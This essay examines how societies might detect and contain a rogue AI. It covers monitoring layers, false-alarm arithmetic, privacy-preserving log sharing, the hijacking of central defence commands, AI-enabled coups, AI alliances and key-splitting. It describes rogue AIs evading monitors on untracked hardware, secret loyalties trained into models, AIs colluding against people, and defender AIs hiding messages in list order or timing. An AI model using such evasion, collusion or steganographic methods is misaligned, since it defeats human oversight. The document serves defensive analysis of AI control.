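This difference may not last. Open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If capable models also start to need fewer chips, a rogue AI could run on hardware that nobody tracks, and Bostrom's argument would apply much more strongly to AI.

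### From data centres to living rooms

Defenders could watch at several levels, from large computing clusters to individual people. Watching more levels leaves a rogue AI fewer places to hide but generally exposes more of people's lives.

| What defenders watch | What they learn about people | What a rogue AI could still do unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Little beyond who owns the chips and how heavily they use them | Run on a small number of stolen or rented machines |
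| Cloud accounts | Who rents computers, how they pay and perhaps what they run | Hijack an honest customer's account |
| Network traffic | Who contacts which services, and when | Run offline, or blend in with ordinary use |
| Agents' actions | Whatever owners ask their agents to do, including private letters and health questions | Run a model without the monitoring software |
| Private devices | Almost everything on a phone or laptop | Hide on equipment outside the scheme, such as a factory controller |
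| People | Conversations, movements and friendships | Work without human helpers |

Computing clusters are the easiest level to watch without intruding on private life. The *Singapore Consensus* describes chips that could attest to who is running what, where and on how much hardware. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the data centre's owner, could hide the content unless the user chose to reveal it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that reports to a government could leak trade secrets or help it control the public. It adds that it is unclear how much extra power the chips would give authoritarian governments, which already have facial recognition and internet censorship.

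Cloud companies could check customers' identities, scan what some of them do, or look for unusual computing patterns. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports criticism that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that scanning would be legal or affordable at the necessary scale. A dangerous job might also use too little computing to stand out.

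Network traffic is more promising if the rogue AI depends on somebody else's model, because it must contact one of a few large providers whenever it needs to reason. The cybersecurity director called watching these connections the most reliable method of detection. But honest developers make the same connections all day, so only an unusual volume or odd timing would stand out. An agent running an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't make these connections, and Bollinger and colleagues described its external traces as "close to zero".

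Software on each device could look for such agents, but it might confuse them with ordinary programs. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs on one Windows computer, repeating the test five times. The harmless programs included "behavioural twins", which acted like agents but contacted non-AI services. Two detection rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also uses other evidence, flagged none and found each agent in most runs. They consider the test too small to rank detectors, and a rogue AI would presumably try harder to hide.

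Watching people would be the most intrusive level and a poor way to find a rogue AI. Bostrom designed the Panopticon to catch human attackers. Its cameras could read a plotter's screen without breaking any encryption, but a rogue AI on an unattended server has no screen to read. The tags might reveal a human accomplice, but even with only one false alarm per person a year, officers would have to examine about 22 million alarms a day.

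Outside monitoring, however extensive, deals poorly with an AI that an organisation has installed itself, because the AI has permission to use the organisation's systems and its access looks normal. Bollinger and colleagues think that detecting whether it has drifted from its owner's aims would take evidence from inside the organisation, such as a comparison of what managers wanted with what the AI recommended.

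### Ten hostile sessions in a billion

The fourth premise also has an arithmetic problem. Suppose people start a billion agent sessions a day, 10 of which belong to a rogue AI, and a monitor detects 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. Each day it would find about 10 hostile sessions and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so each alarm would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

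Real monitors may do worse. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that after years of trying to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but a new rogue AI might not match any of them.

Ordinary misbehaviour by AI systems adds to the difficulty. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 AI conversations that users had shared publicly and found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. That is about 0.4%, although people probably share strange conversations more often than dull ones. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, a billion sessions a day would include nearly 40,000 such incidents, and few of them would be part of an attack.

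A second check could make the alarms manageable. If it cleared 99.9% of the false alarms and kept nine of the 10 true ones, 109 alarms would remain, which one person could review in about nine hours. About one in 12 would be true. The second check would have to clear 99.99% of the false alarms for a remaining alarm to be about as likely true as false.

The second check needs different evidence from the first. Many false alarms would come from security staff whose agents were looking for weaknesses with permission. Another AI model reading the same session might well make the same mistake. Defenders could instead ask the owners of the computers the agent contacted whether they had agreed to a test and whether anyone had broken in.

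How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what happens to those wrongly suspected. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong support for jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. The first-stage alarms in this example flag about 10,000 harmless sessions for each hostile one, which is far too weak a basis for arresting anyone but might justify pausing a session for a few minutes. Someone who started 10 sessions a day would have one wrongly paused about once every three years, although this would happen to security researchers much more often.

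Defenders also don't need to catch every session. If all 10 hostile sessions belong to one rogue AI, a monitor with a 30% chance of detecting each has about a 97% chance of detecting at least one. This holds only if the chances are independent, which they may not be for copies of one model. Defenders could still reduce false alarms by requiring much stronger evidence before raising one.

### Comparing logs without handing them over

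Defenders can reduce the loss of privacy further by limiting what they reveal to one another. Suppose three hospitals suspect that the same rogue AI has entered all of their systems. Their logs contain the internet addresses of patients as well as attackers, so none wants to hand over its full log.

**Private set intersection** lets A find out which addresses also appear in B's log without learning the rest. Scrambling the addresses with a public formula wouldn't hide them. The older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so A could scramble them all and look up the answers. One common method adds secret numbers:

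1. The hospitals turn each address into a number with the same public formula. Suppose one address becomes 2.
2. A chooses a secret number, 3, and sends B the result of 2³, which is 8.
3. B chooses its own secret, 5, and returns 8⁵, which is 32,768. It also sends 2⁵, or 32, for the same address in its own log.
4. A calculates 32³ and gets 32,768 again, so it knows that both logs contain the address.

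Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after a division, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the address. If each log has 1,000 addresses, the hospitals need 4,000 of these calculations in total. A match may still be innocent, since both hospitals probably download updates from the same software company. A dishonest hospital could add a psychiatric clinic's address to its own list to learn whether anyone at B has contacted it.

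**Secure multi-party computation** lets all three hospitals calculate a result from their combined data while keeping the data private. To add up the day's suspicious logins, each hospital splits its count into three random parts that sum to the true number. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

| Hospital | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | True count (secret) |
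|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −25 | 11 | 6 |
| B | −8 | 30 | −17 | 5 |
| C | 14 | 9 | −16 | 7 |
| Sum | 26 | 14 | −22 | 18 |

Each hospital publishes only the sum of the parts it holds. The published sums, 26, 14 and −22, add up to the correct total of 18. This takes six private messages for three hospitals and would take 90 for ten. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract them from the total to learn C's, so a larger group gives better protection. The method also doesn't detect false counts.

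**Federated learning** lets the hospitals train a shared detector without pooling their logs. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own log and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's numbers. If the hospitals change the importance of night-time logins by +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, the coordinator applies the average, +0.2, and sends out the new model for another round. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that changes like these can reveal the data behind them. The hospitals can hide their individual changes by adding them up in secret parts, as they did with the logins, but that would make it harder to notice an infected hospital whose changes trained the detector to ignore the rogue AI.

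**Limited-purpose audit** is for investigators who need actual records. It is a form of what Bostrom calls "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a system reveals anything, and the person asking gets only what the purpose requires. Each hospital could encrypt its logs and split the key with a privacy regulator. An investigator might ask which accounts contacted one hostile address over the weekend. If both key holders agreed, a program would return those account names, record the request and keep the rest of the log encrypted.

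An AI could do the searching. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AIs as monitors and wiping their memories afterwards, which is impossible with human investigators. This protects the records an AI has read but not reported, though it can't undo a report that disclosed too much.

### When harmless answers add up

Even careful answers can expose someone when a questioner combines them. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with AI agents that each held a different table of data. In one example, one agent holds customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The attacker can then infer that John is privately worried about his heart.

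Across 119 scenarios, the researchers measured how often the agents refused sensitive questions and how often harmless requests still succeeded.

| Method of defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reason step by step before answering | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
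| Agents share a history of questions, and any one can veto an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The shared history gave the best balance, but the agents had to pool a record of who had asked what, which is also sensitive. Patil and colleagues used artificial data and gave the attacker a correct plan of attack, so their figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The results give the hospitals a reason to limit how much one investigator can learn in total, because a series of separately approved requests could still reveal a patient's illness.

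### Can defenders watch machines and leave people alone?

As people give AI agents more of their private business, records of what the agents did also become records of their owners' lives. Somebody who asks an agent to dispute a hospital bill may reveal an illness, a debt and a home address in one session. Supporters of monitoring can reply to privacy concerns that the target is a machine, which is largely true for chips and clusters but less true for agents used this way.

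Monitoring can also expand beyond its original purpose, which critics call mission creep. ThinThread, a system that William Binney started at America's National Security Agency, kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to serious crime. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recount in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. A later government could likewise expand a monitor for rogue AI to look for protesters or tax evaders.

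Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future government would only have to switch it on, but he argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. ThinThread counts against this argument, since its careful design didn't prevent a less careful successor. Splitting the keys among independent bodies would make such a change harder, though a determined legislature could still undo the split.

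People may also censor themselves. Bostrom expects those who believe everything is on record to become more guarded and conventional. Some evidence supports this. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. People who feared a monitor was reading their AI sessions might stop asking about an illness or an unpopular political idea, even if nobody looked at their questions.

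Heavy surveillance might make more people want to help a rogue AI. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that some people would destroy civilisation because totalitarian rule radicalised them. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The warning is plausible, but a fictional example doesn't show how often this happens.

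Nielsen thinks better surveillance may be possible. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he believes serious abuse has been rare. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would carry very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He has no finished design, but he points out that most existing systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives, so there are obvious improvements to try.

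Technical difficulty is a weak safeguard against abuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that the chatbot complied with 80% of 15 requests for help with surveillance infrastructure, including one about secretly recording sound in a flat. Preventing a defence system from being used to spy on people would therefore depend mostly on laws and divided control.

As long as the most capable models need many specialised chips, the case for watching everyone is weak. Defenders can monitor large clusters and AI agents that access other people's systems, and open private records only when there is specific evidence. A rogue AI on an unmonitored computer would still have to contact a hospital, a power station or a DNA supplier to do much harm, and each of these could monitor its own systems without monitoring people at home. This approach would fail if the first visible sign of an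 attack were the catastrophe itself, so monitoring needs to be closest where a single successful attack could kill many people.

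## Could a single defence command be captured or abused?

If monitoring reveals a rogue AI in three hospitals, a bakery and a phone company, somebody still has to decide who cuts which connection, and when. One answer is to put every defender AI under a single command, perhaps a government agency.

### The case for one command

A single command saves time because the defenders don't have to negotiate with one another. A group of 100 defenders would need 4,950 agreements to cover every pair, but only 100 if each answered to one command.

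A single command also stops defenders from getting in each other's way. Suppose a hospital's defender is quietly watching a rogue AI to learn which other machines it contacts. If the phone company's defender cuts the connection, the rogue AI can tell that somebody has noticed it, and the hospital loses the trail. A commander who could see both plans would tell the phone company to wait. The commander could also divide the search, so that ten defenders don't scan the same network while nobody checks the next one.

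A single command can also act under one legal authority, without needing thousands of separate consents to clean infected machines. Owners would know whom to blame if a repair went wrong.

The US government tried a mild version of this after Russian spies broke into federal agencies through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a joint group to coordinate the response. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, a central forum improved coordination between agencies and with private companies. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and some agencies had kept less evidence than others.

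In December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected SolarWinds Orion software, and each agency's own staff carried out the order. This supports central coordination but not necessarily central control, because somebody at each agency could have questioned a strange instruction. A command that directly controlled the agencies' defender AIs would be faster, but it would remove that check.

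### What intruders gained from central systems

Anyone who takes over a single defence command gains control of every defender under it. Three spying campaigns against American targets show how much an intruder can get from one well-chosen system.

| Attack | Central system | What the intruders gained |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Updates for a program that monitors networks | A hidden way into the networks of customers who installed the updates |
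| Microsoft key, 2023 | A key for signing proof of a user's identity | Access to almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service |
| Salt Typhoon, discovered in 2024 | Phone companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps | Information about police requests |

SolarWinds sold Orion, which many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) explains that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service first rehearsed the attack by inserting test code into Orion. From February 2020, it hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds later included in official updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, so organisations that updated promptly, as security experts advise, installed the back door.

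The spies compromised nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The security company FireEye exposed the campaign after detecting an intruder in its own systems that November. The attackers also had a central weakness, because their back doors relied on one internet domain. Microsoft and its partners disabled the malicious code by redirecting that domain's traffic.

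In the Microsoft case, a Chinese group called Storm-0558 obtained a key that Microsoft's identity system used to sign login tokens. These tokens confirm people's identity when they open their email, and the key let the group issue its own. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made it work for organisations as well. The group entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

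The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft. Its staff noticed odd activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert they had designed flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge. Members of a joint defence would likewise need their own records of what the command did in their systems, because a hijacked command's own records would be unreliable.

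American phone companies must help the police set up court-ordered wiretaps, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) explains. Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state, exploited this access. It broke into at least nine phone companies and their systems for handling wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). A statement from the FBI and CISA (2024) says that the intruders stole call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. A foreign spy agency could use that information to learn which of its agents the Americans had found.

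The Salt Typhoon hack is the weakest precedent for capturing a single command, because each phone company ran its own wiretap system and the group had to break into several companies. But it shows that intruders can use access built for lawful users. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the wiretap law requires phone companies to protect this access from hackers. EPIC supported the ruling, but the Commission withdrew it that November.

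### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All three groups were spying, but a hijacked defence command could do much more damage because its purpose is to disconnect machines and delete programs. Attackers have already used a central channel for destruction. In June 2017 Russian military hackers sent out malware called NotPetya through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. It wiped computers around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage did comparable harm, although no attacker was involved.

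The spies were also human, with limited time. Orion gave them a possible route into thousands of networks, but SolarWinds estimated that they hacked fewer than 100 customers. Each intrusion probably took skilled work, and every extra victim made discovery more likely. A rogue AI that could run thousands of copies of itself would have less need to choose between targets, though it would still risk discovery.

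AI defenders might be harder to misuse than a signing key in one respect. The key works for whoever holds it, but a defender AI can check an order against its own logs and refuse to disconnect an intensive care ward. This protection lasts only while the model is sound. If the command can also update the defenders' models, an intruder can alter the models before giving orders. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key once it learned of the theft, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model has a hidden aim. The command that gives orders therefore shouldn't also control updates.

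### When the leaders are the danger

The lawful head of a defence command could abuse it without breaking into any system. Suppose a president who expects to lose an election tells the command that a rogue AI has infected computers at the opposition party, two newspapers and the election office. Defender AIs that obeyed could shut down all those computers within minutes.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old protection against coups. People who want to seize a country have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If AIs loyal to a few leaders did the work of soldiers and officials, the leaders could do without people who might refuse.

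Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the president's plan needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AIs replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people are less independent, because they watch what their colleagues do, and exposing a plot doesn't always stop it. But a plot with ten human members is still much easier to keep secret than one with 1,000.

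Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could openly make AIs loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might go undetected in testing and spread to later models that the first one helps to build. A small group could have sole use of the best AI for planning, persuasion or hacking. A single defence command would add to all three dangers because it would put one office in charge of AIs that can enter other people's systems, encourage everyone to run the same approved model, and have a strong claim to the most capable cyber models.

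They want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup and to let auditors search models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Training alone would be a weak safeguard in the president's case, because forged logs from the election office might lead a defender to treat the order to disconnect the office as lawful. Defenders from different suppliers, each checking its own evidence, would be harder to deceive all at once.

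A human coup could also help a rogue AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control those AIs. If the AIs were misaligned, they could keep the power. The commenter accepts that if the AIs handed it back, this would be some evidence that alignment had worked, but it would be an extremely risky test.

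Some concentration of power may still be justified. If a powerful AI can do far more harm than defenders can prevent, somebody has to stop such AIs from spreading, and will need enough force to overcome those who resist. The problem then is how to give many people a say over the few AIs that enforce this.

### An alliance of AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks proposes an alliance of AIs to restrain any AI that tries to dominate. He calls it an "AI Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Its members, both AIs and people, would delegate some of their power to it in return for protection and order.

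The idea comes from anthropology. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the rest and eats first. Christopher Boehm argued that humans largely escaped this because weaker individuals could band together against a bully and weapons let a small person defeat a large one. Hendrycks thinks many AIs with different goals could band together in the same way against one that seeks power, and that this may be the best protection against an AI that is already malicious. He wants developers to build the means for open cooperation among AIs early. The internet's designers left security until later, and decades of repairs have not made up for it.

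The alliance works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose a rogue AI controls 30% of the world's computing power and ten other AIs control 7% each. If computing power decides the outcome, any five of the ten can outweigh the rogue AI, even if the other five stay out. If the rogue AI controls 55%, the others are too weak even together, with 45%. Hendrycks warns that power often ends up in very few hands, and that AIs may have no equivalent of the weapon that lets a small person defeat a larger one.

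Hendrycks also says it would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people, so the alliance must not become independent of humans. He wants a relationship like the one between corals and the algae living inside them. The coral shelters the algae, which pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make. But people may have little to offer advanced AIs in return. Developers could design AIs that function properly only while people are doing well. Hendrycks expects competition among AIs to favour those that get around this requirement, and he hopes only that it would help for a while.

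Critics focus on what happens if the alliance succeeds. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* says that the alliance could become a "singleton", a power that nobody can challenge. It might permanently prevent misaligned AIs from causing ruin, but it would concentrate power to an extreme degree. Island Problem's *Leviathan*, a short critique on an AI risk website, objects that the AIs that coordinate best will dominate those that don't, and may leave people out altogether.

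The critics are right that the comparison with early humans has a weak point. The bands Boehm described restrained bullies because every member feared being dominated. AIs might fear being dominated by one another and still have no objection to dominating people. Hendrycks himself claims only that a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one.

### Five keyholders

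People can keep control of a command by dividing its authority. Suppose the most dangerous orders need digital keys, and five people hold one each: a judge, an opposition politician, the head of the national cyber agency, an engineer and a hospital director. In any crisis, each independently has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, through bribery, threats or hacking, and a 10% chance of being unreachable.

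| Keys needed | Chance that an attacker can give orders | Chance that too few keyholders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If one key is enough, the attacker fails only when all five keyholders are loyal. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the attacker succeeds 41% of the time. If the command needs three keys, the attacker must control at least three keyholders. There are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five, so the chance of controlling exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the much smaller chances of controlling four or five brings the total to about 0.9%. The same calculation gives the chance that three or more keyholders are unreachable, which would block the command.

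A captured keyholder can also do harm by refusing to sign genuine orders. If captured keyholders always refuse, each of the five has a 19% chance of not signing, and the chance that a genuine order is blocked when three keys are required rises from 0.9% to about 5%.

The command doesn't need the same number of keys for every order. Two might be enough to block an address for an hour, since a false order would do little harm and delay could be harmful. Wiping 10,000 computers might need four, because nobody can undo it.

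These benefits depend on the keyholders being independent. Suppose they all keep their keys on the same model of phone, and an attacker has a 1% chance of knowing a flaw that opens every phone. If three of the five keys are required, the chance of capture roughly doubles, from 0.9% to 1.8%. Requiring all five would no longer help much, because the chance can't fall below 1%. If the attacker had a 10% chance of knowing the flaw, five keyholders would give no better protection against capture than one.

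### One model behind many defenders

Defender AIs that run on the same model share its flaws, even if they have separate owners and no commander. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this risk in large groups of AI agents. They work for the Federal Reserve, though the views are their own. They show mathematically that when agents share a model, the risk to the whole group can't fall below a certain level, however many agents are added. Banks and regulators, by contrast, usually assume that if one institution makes a mistake, the others can absorb the loss.

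Sharing a model can also attract attackers. Suppose finding a way to hijack one model costs an attacker $1 million, and each hijacked defender is worth $10,000. If 50 defenders use the model, the attacker would earn $500,000, which is less than the attack costs. If 1,000 use it, the attacker would earn $10 million. Dividing the 1,000 equally among four models would leave each model worth attacking, at $2.5 million. Dividing them among 20 would reduce each model's value to $500,000, but there may not be 20 separate models good enough for the work.

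Using different models doesn't remove every shared risk because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, agents also influence one another. If agents defer more to their peers under stress, they can fail together even without a common flaw, and one hijacked agent may persuade others to follow it. For example, a defender that sees 50 others disconnect a hospital may take that as evidence that the hospital is dangerous, even though most of the 50 were copying one another.

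The paper concludes that monitoring can't remove the risk shared by agents that depend on the same model, and that people have to reduce it beforehand by limiting dependence on any one model. It favours removing an agent's ability to cause irreversible harm. A defence command that can disconnect computers but can't wipe them can't destroy their data, whoever controls it. The paper is preliminary, its numbers are only illustrative, and its result about irreversible harm assumes that no review can catch the action in time.

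### Alternatives to a permanent command

Several designs would let defenders work together without permanently obeying one command.

| Design | Speed in an attack | What its leaders could abuse | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent single command | Very fast | Every defender, at any time | Every defender |
| Common protocols, no command | Fast warnings, but each owner decides how to act | Their own defenders, and false warnings | One owner's defenders, or everyone who shares a software flaw |
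| Mutual-aid agreements | Slower, because a member must ask for help | Their own defenders and any they borrow | One member's defenders and any it has borrowed |
| Temporary command | Fast once it starts | Every defender, until the powers expire | Every defender, until the powers expire |
| Decentralised defence | Immediate where protection is already in place | Defenders in one area | One area at a time, unless areas share a flaw |

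**Common protocols** give defenders the same message format and identity checks but leave each owner in charge. A phone company's defender could warn every hospital within seconds, and each hospital would decide what to do. An intruder who took over the phone company could send false warnings but couldn't order anyone to act on them.

A protocol can still create a common weakness if everyone runs the same software for it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption program OpenSSL that left about half a million trusted websites open to theft of passwords and keys. Sites that used other software for the same protocol did not have the flaw. Defenders would therefore need several independently written versions of their communication software.

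**Mutual-aid agreements** go further by lending defenders to a member under attack. In 1996, Congress approved a compact that lets American states help each other in disasters such as hurricanes. The state that asks for help directs the borrowed crews' work, but the crews keep their own leaders, and the lending state may hold back what it needs for its own protection. A hospital could lend a defender AI on similar terms and keep the power to switch it off.

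A limit on lending also limits what an intruder can capture. Suppose ten hospitals have ten defenders each, and each lends out at most two. An intruder who took over one hospital while it was borrowing two defenders from each of the others would control 28, the hospital's own ten and 18 on loan, instead of all 100. But help arrives only after the victim asks for it, and in July 2026 Hugging Face may not have known for two days that it needed help.

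**Temporary powers** are meant to keep the speed of a single command while limiting how long anyone can misuse that command. An emergency command might end after 48 hours unless a separate body renewed it. The defenders' credentials would expire at the same time, so a leader who refused to step down could no longer direct them.

The body that renews the powers needs a reason to refuse. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because presidents had renewed it every year. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule, under which a legislature would have to approve each extension by a growing majority. The threshold would start at a simple majority and rise to 60%, 70% and finally 80%, when just over a fifth of the members could end the emergency by voting no.

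An expiry date protects better against slow abuse of power than against an intruder that acts quickly. A president who wanted to silence the press for years would have to keep winning votes to renew the powers, but a rogue AI could do enormous damage well within 48 hours. The AI might also fake an attack so that the government would activate the defence command, which the AI had prepared to hijack. Temporary powers therefore still need shared keys and a short list of permitted orders.

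**Decentralised defence**, which Vitalik Buterin favours, depends least on anyone's orders. In *My response to AI 2027*, he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". This means safer software and hardware, and AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their users. He hopes that the local authorities in charge of physical security will choose locally developed and open-source tools, and fears that governments will all come to depend on one supplier.

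Buterin objects to a single dominant AI mainly because nobody could respond if it turned out to be misaligned. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts about defence without one. He expects software developers eventually to have AIs that find a program's flaws before its release, which would leave attackers few to exploit in the most important systems. He also accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one AI gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants advanced technology to spread widely.

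Armour takes years to build, though, and does little to remove a rogue AI that has already spread. It may also reach rich hospitals long before poor ones. Distributing powerful AI widely to strengthen defenders would also give some of it to attackers. But a well-protected hospital stays protected when the network fails or the government is slow, and someone who hijacks a command centre can't use the hospital's air filters to harm patients.

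### Could the defenders' channels carry collusion?

Defender AIs need a way to communicate even without a commander, and they could use it to conspire. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to turn a software service into a message board before they could organise. Defender AIs would have an approved channel from the start, and permission to act on other people's machines.

People could read the AIs' messages, but there may be far too many, and AIs might hide one message inside another. Even if defenders may send only lists of hostile addresses, two AIs that had agreed on a code could hide a message in the order of a list. Ten addresses can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each order could stand for a different secret message.

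A relay between the defenders could prevent this by sorting every list before passing it on, but a defender could still hide a signal in its choice of which addresses to report. If it has seen 20 hostile addresses and reports ten, it can choose those ten in 184,756 ways. The relay could require it to report all 20, and an auditor could compare the report with the defender's logs. Sending messages at fixed times would stop defenders from hiding signals in the delays between messages, but it would also hold up urgent warnings.

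Each restriction also makes the defence less useful. Defenders that can exchange only sorted addresses can't explain why they suspect a hospital's server or discuss a new kind of attack. The relay becomes a central point that an intruder could use to block real warnings, so the defenders would need more than one relay. Copies of the same model might also act together without exchanging messages, if each correctly predicted what the others would do. Monitoring the channel would not detect this, which is another reason for defenders to run on different models.
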